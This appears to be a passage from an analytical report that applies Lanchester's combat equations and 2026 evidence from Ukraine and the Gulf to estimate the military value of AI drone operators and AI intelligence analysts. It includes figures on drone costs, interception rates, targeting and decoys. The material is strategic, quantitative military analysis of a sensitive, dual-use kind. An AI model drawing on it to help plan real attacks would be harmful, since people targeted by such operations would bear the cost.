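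If 100 defenders are hidden, and each attacker's blind fire is at first a tenth as deadly as a defender's aimed fire, it would take about 447 attackers to match them. In the open, with equal weapons, 100 attackers would be enough.

The units of a larger force can also get in one another's way. MacKay describes a small, highly effective force that is surrounded by enemies and finds targets easily, while most of the larger force cannot get into a position to shoot. Applied to the 300 and the 950, MacKay's equations for this case leave about 230 of the 950 by the time the 300 have lost half their aircraft. The remaining 150 would then win even if the rest of the battle followed the square law.

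### How the laws fare against real battles

The best-known support for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the fortified island that US forces captured from Japan in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the law to records of American troop numbers during the battle and judged the match good. Stymfal (2022) repeated the fit by computer in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*. The square law accounted for 99.4% of the variation in American troop numbers over 36 days, compared with 90.3% for the linear law.

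Engel's fit implies that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American attacker. The United States began with 54,000 troops against 21,500 and added 19,000 more by the sixth day. Under the square law with Engel's coefficients, the original 54,000 would have won without reinforcements, with about 23,000 still in action. If all 73,000 had been there from the start, about 54,000 would have remained. The extra troops would have reduced American casualties by about 12,000, because the defenders would have had less time to inflict them.

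The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Stymfal found that many equations between the standard laws, or close to them, also explained more than 99% of the variation. The rate at which defenders inflicted casualties, which the law treats as constant, varied widely from day to day and tended to fall. The data also include daily losses for only one side, so both Engel and Stymfal had to calculate Japanese numbers from the model they were fitting.

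Day-by-day records from both sides of a battle are very rare, as Bracken (1995) noted in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, so a detailed database of the German offensive of December 1944 gave researchers one of their best chances to test Lanchester's laws. Bracken combined tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and troops into a single measure of strength and fitted four models to it. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

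Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, reached a similar result for two campaigns. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently fitted better than the others. At Kursk in 1943, the side with more tanks also lost more of them. The square law allows for this, since the 950 aircraft also lose more than the 300, but a law must also match the losses day by day, and those fits were poor.

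*Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) achieved nearly perfect fits by treating each day of the battle as a separate engagement with its own coefficients, but its fits to the battle as a whole were weak. Because the daily coefficients are fitted after the fact, a planner cannot use them to predict the next battle. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that works with databases of historical combat, says of the tests on Kursk and the Ardennes that "they failed".

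Bracken's approach also estimates how much numbers matter from the data. Each side's losses depend on enemy numbers raised to a power *p* and on its own numbers raised to a power *q*. Fighting strength is then quality times numbers to the power 1 + *p* − *q*. This exponent is 2 under the square law, where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and 1 under the linear law, where both are 1. MacKay reports that Hartley's analysis of a range of battles gave *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.75, which makes the exponent 0.7.

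At that exponent, quality matters more than numbers, and matching the 300 good aircraft would take about 6,900 plain ones. The 950 plain aircraft win only if the exponent is above about 1.9. RAND's illustration therefore holds only if combat follows the square law almost exactly, and the historical record gives little reason to expect this over a whole campaign.

The square law might still hold in a single dogfight or tank engagement. MacKay expected the law to fit historical data poorly, because record-keeping is difficult in battles that meet its conditions of constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and well-recorded campaigns are more likely to consist of many small engagements of different kinds. Most of the data also come from ground warfare in the 1940s, so they are an uncertain guide to aircraft or drones.

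In a broader objection, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the way a force fights explains more about modern battles than its numbers or technology. Skilled armies use cover, spread out, coordinate infantry with tanks and artillery, and keep reserves behind the front. In Operation Goodwood, one of his cases, the British attacked in Normandy in July 1944 with massive air support and far more tanks than the Germans had, but could not break through a deep defence.

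A modeller could include such skill in the quality coefficients, but quality would then no longer be a fixed property of a tank or an aircraft, and nobody could be confident of its value before the fighting started. If Biddle is right, a state might gain more from AI planners that improved how its army fights than from AI pilots for extra drones. But much of the skill he describes belongs to junior leaders under fire, whom a planner in a data centre cannot replace.

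### Where AI workers enter the equations

The square law describes units that destroy enemy units and can themselves be destroyed. AI workers that operate armed drones come closest to fitting this description, although the drones are the units to count. If an enemy shoots one down, the state can assign its AI operator to another drone within seconds.

A state with 10,000 drones but only enough human pilots to fly 1,000 at a time could put ten times as many in the air by adding 9,000 AI operators. Under the square law, its force would then be a hundred times as strong. Another 10,000 operators would add nothing without more drones. The hundredfold gain also depends on all the drones reaching the fight together, a condition that recent models of drone swarms examine more closely.

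The square law does not apply to analysts and planners, because they do not shoot at one another. A state with a hundred times as many analysts therefore does not have ten thousand times the analytical strength. Converting analysts into an equivalent number of tanks would be no better. MacKay criticises a similar shortcut in military teaching, which gives each tank a weight of 30 and so counts 1,000 troops and 20 tanks as 1,600 units. Under the square law, strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to effectiveness, so a tank's greater effectiveness cannot be counted as extra troops.

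Support troops are a closer comparison. In MacKay's model, they don't fight but make fighting units more effective. Each unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops per fighting unit raised to a power *κ*. If *κ* is ½, 10% more support makes each unit about 5% more effective.

That model can give a rough idea of the value of a hundredfold lead in AI workers, although this stretches the formula far beyond the cases MacKay had in mind. With *κ* at ½, a hundred times as much support would make each fighting unit ten times as effective. Under the square law, that is equivalent to having about 3.2 times as many units. In a battle between two otherwise equal forces of 1,000 units, the side with more AI workers would win with about 949 left. With *κ* at 0.1, its units would be only about 1.6 times as effective, and it would win with about 607 left. No battle has shown what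 *κ* would be at such ratios, and it probably falls once analysts start running out of useful things to find.

Analysts can also change which law applies. If they pinpoint the 100 defenders hidden in the wood, the attackers can aim at them, and the number of attackers needed to match them falls from about 447 to 100. This gain depends on finding particular targets before they move, unlike the gain from a general improvement in planning.

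Lanchester's equations are least useful for modeling hacking. A defender who blocks an intrusion does not destroy the hacker behind it, so neither side's numbers shrink. The contest instead changes the supply of flaws that attackers have not yet found and defenders have not yet fixed. This may produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender.

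## Drone swarms and AI operators

Drones are the most direct way to turn AI workers into fighting units, because flying one remotely is computer work. In the earlier example, adding 9,000 AI operators to 1,000 human pilots made a drone force a hundred times as strong. That result assumed that only a shortage of pilots kept drones on the ground, and that drones wear each other down as units do in Lanchester's model. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf now provide a good deal of evidence on both assumptions.

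### Swarms and precise mass

A drone swarm is a group of autonomous drones that coordinate to achieve a goal. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots working independently are not a swarm. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on hitting their targets.

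In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated underwater drones that divide up an area, search it and carry the results back to base. When a drone is lost, so are any results it hasn't shared. In one example without sharing, losses cut the area covered from 100% to 66%. Drones that shared data could coordinate to rearrange the search and cover for the missing ones.

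The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for uncrewed weapons that are highly accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024, *Stealth and Scale*). The term is broader than "swarm", since it also covers a thousand Shaheds that each fly to a target alone. Armed forces used to have to choose between accuracy and numbers. In the Second World War, fewer than 20% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. Later guided weapons were accurate, but they cost so much that the United States bought fewer of them and relied on quality. Commercial electronics, satellite services and AI have since made accuracy cheap. Horowitz and Schwartz expect cheap drones to complement submarines and stealth aircraft, which can still survive if the enemy can't find them.

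### The case for winning by quantity

On 17 March 2026 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article arguing that drone swarms could win through numbers. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises it. According to the article, the pursuit of peak performance has made weapons more expensive to develop, build and maintain. Small, cheap drones could replace some of those weapons, and a swarm whose members share information could fight with all its drones at once. The article cites Lanchester's square law in support.

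They say this depends on a state keeping costs down, mass-producing the drones and continuing to supply them to its units. They also accept that morale, command and training affect combat, but think drones can make up for some of this because drones don't tire. Humans would still set objectives, make strategic judgements and respond to surprises. McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, thinks this insistence on human control could reduce what autonomous weapons achieve.

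The American case is similar. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper by Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), describes a style of warfare that uses large numbers of attritable drones, each costing orders of magnitude less than today's military platforms and just good enough for its part of the mission. The paper argues that such drones could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces, if the Pentagon changes its doctrine, training and purchasing. If both countries followed this advice, neither would gain much from having many drones unless it had many more than the other.

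The square law also fits drones that destroy themselves poorly, because it assumes that survivors keep shooting, and a Shahed strikes only once. If a defence always stops 92% of the drones sent against it, 80 out of 1,000 get through, and doubling the attack doubles that to 160. But if the defence has 920 interceptors and each stops one drone, an attack by 2,000 gets 1,080 through, more than thirteen times as many as an attack by 1,000. Extra drones therefore add most once the defence runs out of interceptors, which is the same threshold effect as in Hughes's salvo equations.

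### How many people a drone needs

Even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Stronger together* (2026), unless it follows a preprogrammed path. The drone maker RSI Europe says that a team flying first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft whose pilots steer through goggles, needs a second pilot if it uses another drone to relay the signal. The second pilot launches, positions and recovers the relay drone and manages its batteries for the whole mission. A team that moves around also needs a driver. Smaller teams are possible, but they work more slowly and make more mistakes. Large, older drones can need 150 to 200 people, Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

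Pilots also take time to train. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that training takes 39 days for a basic Mavic quadcopter and close to two months for an FPV drone. Russia has still expanded its drone units quickly. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, estimated in Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success* that they grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May.

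Fairly simple software already lets one person direct several drones. The Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group flies bombers to targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, over 25 minutes each way. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that route-planning software flies up to five bombers on this journey, and one pilot connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar system for cargo drones, which helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. Pei and Shi's *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起* (2026) reports the highest ratio, from a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a formation of a hundred drones.

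The table applies these ratios to a force with 10,000 drones in the air. It leaves out the people who arm, launch and repair them.

| Arrangement | Human operators | AI operators |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | 10,000 | 0 |
| One pilot per five drones | 2,000 | 0 |
| One soldier per hundred drones | 100 | 0 |
| One AI worker per drone | 0 | 10,000 |

Even the lowest estimate of America's military AI workforce, 550,000, is more than fifty times those 10,000 AI operators. But a rival that could use the Swedish method in combat would need only 100 soldiers, and no human-level AI, to control as many drones. Flying in formation during an exercise is much easier than finding and attacking targets under fire, so each soldier could probably control fewer drones in combat. Still, as ordinary autopilots improve, having an AI operator for every drone becomes less of an advantage.

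### When pilots stop being the limit

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, reports that Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 6,700 a day. If each flight lasts half an hour, that is roughly 3,300 hours of flying a day, which 140 AI workers could cover by working around the clock. Flights cluster at certain times, so a commander might want ten times as many AI workers, or 1,400.

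Even with greater production, drones would occupy few AI workers. LSE IDEAS (2026) forecasts that Ukraine will make seven million drones in 2026. Flying all of them at an even rate over the year would occupy about 400 AI workers. Ten million AI workers could launch the whole year's output at once, but three million of them would have no drone to fly, and the supply would be used up within half an hour.

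The limit then becomes the number of airframes rather than the number of pilots, and a lead in AI does not guarantee a lead in airframes. The United States has far more AI chips than any other country. Yet an opinion article in Breaking Defense (July 2026) criticized a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed, because it would produce hundreds of drones while Iran was making tens of thousands. Whether AI workers could help factories catch up depends on components and machinery.

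Flying also seems to be a small part of what drone units do. The Institute for the Study of War puts Russia's production of FPV drones in 2025 at around two million, or about 167,000 a month. Russia's drone units had 86,000 people at the end of that year, which works out to about two FPV drones per person per month. The comparison is rough because the units also fly reconnaissance drones and bombers, but most of their time must go to other work, such as carrying drones forward, arming and repairing them, waiting and hiding. AI running in a data centre can't do any of that work. If it replaced two pilots in a crew of six, the same number of soldiers could support only 50% more drones.

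Robots might take over some of the physical work, but Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned in the Euromaidan Press article that launching drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and needs more people.

### What a skilled pilot for every drone would add

AI operators could still raise the quality of piloting, even if none flew better than a skilled human. LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80% of a mission's success. Business Insider's *Armies need their own drone air force flown by specialist soldiers* (2024) reports Ukrainian data in which dedicated drone formations raised the efficiency of some missions from 10% to as much as 70%. With AI operators, a state could give every drone a skilled pilot, including the drones that beginners now fly.

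An AI pilot, however skilled, would face the same weather and jamming as a human pilot. In War on the Rocks, a former member of a Ukrainian drone team reports that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target. The figure falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference.

AI operators would be safer than human drone pilots. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in Odessa Journal's *Oleksandr Syrskyi* that his forces struck about 10,000 positions of Russian drone operators in May 2026. AI operators in a distant data centre would be out of range of such strikes, but the soldiers launching the drones would still be within range.

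A distant operator depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming, but its near end still needs a connection to the data centre, and its range is limited. Molloy gives a typical range of only 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with reports of 40 to 50 since then. While the links held, AI operators could make drones that cannot communicate with one another behave like a swarm by sharing what each drone saw. If the enemy cut the links, each drone would have to operate on its own.

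The alternative is to put the AI on board. The head of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering estimated in Euromaidan Press that a drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A night-flying FPV drone with a human pilot and automatic target tracking costs about $700, so the autonomous drone would have to hit roughly three to four times as often to cost the same per target. Resilience Media quotes an estimate that autonomy raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, which would usually be enough. But a team that already hits on 43% of its sorties could hit at most 2.3 times as often, which would not make up for the higher price. Autonomy could still be worth the money where pilots are scarce or jamming is heavy. A computer cheap enough for such a drone would probably run something much simpler than human-level AI.

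### Millions of drones in Ukraine

Molloy estimates that Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, while the Institute for the Study of War puts the figure closer to three million. Drones now cause most battlefield casualties, about 80% by Molloy's account. ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026) reports that Syrskyi put Ukraine's advantage in FPV drones at 1.5 to 1 in June 2026.

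If FPV drones of equal quality fought each other under the square law, that lead would make Ukraine's drone force 2.25 times as strong as Russia's, and its advantage would grow as the fighting went on. But most FPV drones attack soldiers and vehicles, so the square law describes them poorly, and Russia's other strengths make the war a poor test of numbers alone. Even with millions of drones in use, the front has stayed largely static. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes both sides struggling to build up an advantage and exploit it on a battlefield full of sensors and weapons.

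Large numbers of drones have achieved more against fixed targets. According to Molloy, Ukraine's long-range launches grew from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 by March 2026. Between January and May 2026, its strikes hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries and shut down nearly 40% of the country's primary refining capacity, even though Russia claimed to have shot down 9,418 Ukrainian drones in May. In June, Ukraine hit a refinery that supplies about 40% of Moscow's fuel, although more than 100 air defence systems surrounded the city.

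These campaigns also involve a lot of desk work. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that tactics matter more than the drone in such missions, because planners have to map every possible route and check the terrain and altitude at each critical point. AI workers could do this separately for each of 7,000 drones and revise the routes whenever an air defence battery moved. This planning would probably be a better use for them than flying the drones.

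Russia has sent its own waves of Shaheds against Ukrainian cities and power stations. According to Molloy, Ukraine intercepted 92% of them in May 2026. Syrskyi counted about 4,000 brought down that month, which would imply that around 350 got through. Even a small share getting through does serious damage when the attacks are large and the power stations cannot move. Ukraine brought down 27% more Shaheds in May than in April, so its defences were growing along with the attacks.

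Ukraine could afford this because it found cheaper ways to shoot drones down. The table compares the price of one shot with the $35,000 price of a Shahed. The figure for interceptor drones comes from Molloy, and the figures for the other two come from Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran*.

| Weapon | Cost per shot | Multiple of the Shahed's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 |
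| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000–5,000 | 0.03–0.14 |

If a $5,000 interceptor drone hit only one time in three, each kill would cost $15,000, still less than half the price of the Shahed. The Patriot's poor cost ratio, often given as proof that cheap drones favour the attacker, supports that conclusion only while the defender has nothing cheaper to fire.

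### The Gulf in 2026

Defenders in the Gulf were less well prepared. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Israel, US bases and several Gulf states. Horowitz and Kahn report that by 2 March the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles aimed at it. After eight days the count had reached 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, according to Zakaria's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*.

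At $35,000 each, 1,422 drones would have cost Iran about $50 million. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost $5.7 billion and used up more than two years of production at the 2025 rate of about 600 missiles a year. The Emirates had other weapons, so they did not need a Patriot for every drone, but missiles were still in short supply. Reports of possible shortages appeared within two days, and Ukraine's president said the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022.

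Defenders shot down most of the drones. Those that got through destroyed targets including US radars, and one attack killed six American service members. When the fighting escalated again in July, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities said in *Iranian missiles show deadly precision amid U.S.-Iran war escalation* (2026) that Iran had rebuilt its forces faster than expected and that its attacks were becoming more precise. Cheap drones helped a weaker state stay in the war and inflict losses on stronger ones, though that is far short of defeating them.

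The number of pilots hardly mattered in Iran's Shahed attacks, because the drones can follow a preprogrammed route to a fixed target such as a refinery or a radar. AI operators would have helped more against moving targets, such as ships and missile launchers, if the drones had cameras and reliable links.

### How fast countermeasures arrive

On 7 March 2024 a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable and could not be jammed. Ukraine was using the same method a week later, although one manufacturer told Molloy that it had built its first such drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive. Soldiers used shotguns against these drones. Radio-controlled drones mainly used two frequency bands in 2023 but later spread across a range of about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which took many more jammers to cover.

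One of Molloy's interviewees said changes now come weekly. Major modifications to long-range drones take four to six weeks. Drake's commentary quotes a RUSI estimate that drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to twelve weeks to stay effective. If a state built a million drones before a war, many of them might therefore be obsolete within the first few months. Large numbers of AI programmers could speed up the software changes, though an enemy with the same AI could also develop countermeasures faster.

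Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at RUSI, told Forces News that "the bit that flies is very easy to make". It is harder to get the drone to the right place, extract its information and update it so that it still works the next day, and some of that work suits AI. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, his colleague Justin Bronk warns Western armed forces not to depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does.

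### What the 2026 models add

Lanchester's equations leave out where the forces are, but real drones have to cross ground, come into range and get past defences. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point, 2026) models the fighting along a line. A swarm of attackers flies along the line towards a target, passing a fixed defence and a group of defending drones that chase the swarm. The attackers do not shoot back.

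When the fixed defence and the chasing drones had the same strength and range, about 55% of the attackers survived the fixed defence alone, about 10% survived the drones alone, and just under 6% survived both together. The drones did better because they could keep pace with the swarm and keep shooting. The researchers attribute this advantage to how they modelled the pursuit.

The model also covers interceptors that destroy themselves. Let *A* be the number of attackers, *D* the number of interceptors and *α* the number of interceptors lost for each attacker destroyed. If there is no fixed defence and everyone is in range, the equations are:

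d*A*/d*t* = −*kAD* and d*D*/d*t* = −*αkAD*

Dividing and integrating as before shows that *D* − *αA* stays constant, which is the linear law. If it takes two interceptors to bring down one attacker, stopping 1,000 attackers takes 2,000 interceptors, and sending them all at once doesn't reduce that number. Randow and colleagues present their results as illustrations of the model, which they have not fitted to combat data.

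Clark and colleagues let both sides shoot. In another of their simulations, attackers fly towards a valuable target and try to go around the defenders that come out to meet them. When the defenders' weapon range *R*<sub>d</sub> is more than about 0.6 times the attackers' range *R*<sub>a</sub>, their results imply that stopping *N* attackers takes roughly this many defenders:

defenders needed = 10 × e<sup>−1.8*R*<sub>d</sub>/*R*<sub>a</sub></sup> × *N* × (*λ*<sub>a</sub>/*λ*<sub>d</sub>)<sup>0.6</sup>

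Here *λ*<sub>a</sub> and *λ*<sub>d</sub> are the attackers' and defenders' rates of fire. With equal weapons, 50 attackers require about 83 defenders, because dodging gives the attackers an advantage. If the defenders fire twice as fast but have only two-thirds of the range, the number of defenders required rises to about 99.

With an exponent of 0.6, a side in this simulation needs about 3.7 times as many units to offset a ninefold advantage in rate of fire, compared with three times as many under Lanchester's square law. Numbers therefore count for nearly as much as that law implies. Even so, the 950 plain aircraft in the earlier example would not be enough to match 300 that were nine times as good, which would take about 1,120. Both figures are extrapolations, since the simulated rates of fire differed by at most a factor of four.

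Adding defending drones is an inefficient way to make up for weapons with too short a range. When the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, the attacking swarm became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. A defence that needed 83 drones with adequate weapons might then need 830 to 8,300. The researchers think the critical range is probably linked to the distance at which attackers start to steer around defenders. AI operators would not solve this range problem unless they could get the drones closer to the attackers.

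In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) show how much such estimates depend on the model. They used three models to calculate how many defenders it takes to protect a valuable target from 50 attackers, choosing the best flight paths for the defenders each time. The models differ in how they treat drones that have probably been destroyed.

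| Treatment of destroyed defenders | Needed if attackers have 10% more range | Needed if defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| They go on repelling attackers | 21 | 21 |
| Their influence fades as their chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
| Their influence ends when that chance falls to 50% | 65 | 30 |

In the first model, attackers keep swerving to avoid defenders that have almost certainly been destroyed, so the computer learns to use destroyed defenders to protect the target, an error the researchers call "ghost herding". In a larger test with 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, the other two models came close to the results of 200 simulations in which drones were destroyed at random, while the first greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival.

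In the two better models, moving the 10% range advantage from the attackers to the defenders saves 15 drones in one and 35 in the other. A planner who trusted the first model would see no benefit from the longer range, and would send 21 drones when at least 30 are needed.

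## Millions of AI analysts and the limits of what they can find

Intelligence analysts and staff officers turn the output of sensors, spies and intercepted messages into decisions about where to send forces and what to attack. They do nearly all of this work at a desk, so AI workers could probably take over more of it than of most other military jobs.

### From collection to decision

Armed forces usually describe intelligence as a cycle. A commander asks a question, such as where the enemy keeps its missile launchers. Collection managers decide which satellites, drones, listening posts or agents might find the answer, and assign them to the task. Specialists and software then make the raw material usable by decoding intercepts, translating documents and matching images to a map. Analysts compare the pieces, judge how reliable each one is and write down what they believe. They send the result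 to the commander, whose next question starts the cycle again.

Staff officers then turn the answer into a plan. They draft several courses of action, work out the fuel, ammunition and timing for each, consider how the enemy might respond, and recommend one. For an air strike, they also choose a weapon, check for civilians nearby and assess the damage afterwards.

The worst shortage of people has been in the middle of the cycle. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that some American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded round-the-clock video that nobody ever watched. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. If those years include no days off, about 31,000 analysts could keep up. Even 550,000 AI workers, the lowest estimate for an American military AI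 workforce, could review all the images almost 18 times over.

Analysts have also spent much of their time on clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's main effort to bring AI into targeting, said that gathering data used to take 97% of their time. If AI workers did all the gathering, the same people could in principle do about 33 times as much analysis.

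### The case for examining everything

With enough AI workers, an agency could examine every image, intercept and captured document soon after it arrived. It could also go back to old material whenever a new clue made it relevant. Agencies with only human analysts can rarely do this, because the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of reports. Ten thousand reports form about 50 million pairs. If comparing each pair took one minute, about 104,000 AI workers could check them all in an eight-hour day.

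Faster processing has helped in war before. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes a system that the US National Security Agency deployed in Iraq in 2007 to counter roadside bombs. It combined intercepts with satellite images, reports from the ground and material from raids. Because the data was processed in Iraq, it reached troops in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks.

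The largest published saving in labour comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, Project Maven's main software platform, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, but the corps made this saving with software that was far from human-level AI. A state with few AI workers and good software might therefore keep up with a much larger AI workforce on routine targeting.

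Planners could also compare many more plans. If the quality of draft plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. The first hundredfold increase roughly doubles the gain, and the second adds only about a third.

Those gains depend on the staff being able to recognise the best plan. If its estimates of the plans' quality correlate at only 0.5 with their true quality, the gains halve, and choosing from 1,000 plans is little better than choosing from ten with perfect judgement. The estimates are often poor because the staff doesn't know where the enemy is or what it intends, and extra planners can't supply that information.

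### When the analysts run out of material

Analysts can only examine what someone has collected. Suppose an enemy has 100 mobile missile launchers, and a state's drones record 10,000 hours of video a day. On a typical day, 30 of the launchers appear in the video and the other 70 are never filmed. The state has 250 analysts who each watch eight hours of video a day, or 2,000 hours in total. They choose the most promising fifth of the recordings, which shows 15 launchers.

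| Analysts | Hours recorded | Hours watched | Launchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 15 |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 25,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30 |
| 25,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60 |

A hundredfold increase in analysts only doubles the number of launchers found. The first thousand extra analysts produce the whole gain, because the other 23,750 have nothing new to watch. In the last row, the state also doubles its cameras, and the number of launchers found doubles again because the new cameras cover different ground equally well.

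Extra analysts add less once a state has enough to examine everything it collects, and it can reach that point quickly. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). If the average stream lasted an hour, about 210 people could watch them all. American collection is far larger, and if it came to 30 times Maxar's daily output in 2022, examining all of it once would take about 930,000 analysts. In that case, a state with one million AI analysts would gain much less from a second million than from the first.

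Analysts can help raise the ceiling somewhat. By studying roads, terrain and past sightings, they could point the same cameras at likelier places, perhaps catching 45 launchers a day instead of 30. They could also search commercial images and social media, or work from intercepts and documents stolen by hackers. But each of these sources is also limited, and Grossman and Goldman consider the lack of large amounts of good data a fundamental limitation on military AI.

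Examining more material also produces more false alarms. Suppose AI workers examine a million images of vehicles, of which 100 show launchers. If they recognise 95% of the launchers and mistake 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, they will report 95 real launchers and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred will be right. A second look with independent errors would cut the false reports to about 100 and keep about 90 of the real ones. Copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so a different sensor would probably help more than a second copy.

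### Can hiding keep pace with finding?

Burdette and colleagues at RAND argue that AI will also help forces hide, so better analysis won't necessarily make the battlefield transparent. They describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deception as systematically as other software plans air strikes. ScienceBlog reports that such a system might coordinate decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces if that added to the confusion.

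Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that a hider has complete data on its own forces, while the finder has to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data about them. They also describe how to automate fakes with two competing AI models. One generates false sensor readings, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves through the competition. The hider can also mix fakes into its genuine radio traffic, which leaves the finder with few clean examples to learn from.

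Some of these fakes would be meant to fool machines. *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (Corn, 2026) describes generative AI that creates false radar, heat and acoustic signatures. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, warns that a false signature could draw an enemy strike onto civilians, and says the law on who would be responsible is unsettled.

RAND's second argument is about the computation needed to combine data from several sensors. Analysts have to decide which detections come from the same object. If three sensors each detect ten vehicles, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to match the detections. An eleventh vehicle multiplies that number by 121, so a hundredfold lead in computing would not be enough to handle one more vehicle by trying every combination. Combining sensor data is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly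 as the problem grows.

NP-hardness is weaker evidence for the hider than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of towns is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes through thousands of stops every day. If the ten vehicles are kilometres apart, most of the 13 trillion combinations would require a truck to cross a valley impossibly fast between two sightings, and software can quickly discard them. An approximate answer is often good enough for a missile that can search for its target as it arrives.

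Geist and Blumenthal claim more narrowly that existing systems work fairly well when there is little noise and clutter but get worse quickly in harder conditions. This seems more useful than the theoretical result. An enemy that wants to hide will create clutter on purpose, so success in peacetime or against a careless opponent may be a poor guide to how well the systems will work against such an enemy.

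RAND's point about missing information is harder to answer. Suppose an army parks nine decoys beside every launcher, and nothing in the searching side's images distinguishes them. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of being real, whether one analyst or ten million study the images. Only new information can change that, such as a heat reading that shows which engine has been running.

Seeing everything may not be enough either. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* notes that the Romans at Cannae could see almost all of Hannibal's army but misread what it would do.

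### What it costs to hide

Decoys use money that the hiding side could have spent on weapons. Armies in the American Civil War used wooden "Quaker guns", which Finabel (2025) cites as an early example of military decoys. A modern decoy may also have to fool radar, heat sensors and radio receivers.

Whether a decoy is worth its price depends largely on what the enemy fires at it. Suppose a launcher has nine decoys that cost $100,000 each, or $900,000 in total. Hitting all ten targets would cost the enemy $10 million with $1 million missiles, but only $350,000 with $35,000 Shaheds. Cheap drones therefore make expensive decoys less useful, as well as making it easier to attack in large numbers.

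A separate RAND report found that "adversarial attacks", which alter an object's appearance so that AI fails to recognise it, pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacker has to know a lot about the AI system, and combining different sensors reduces the risk further. But the report also found that other ways of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective, so hiding from AI may still work.

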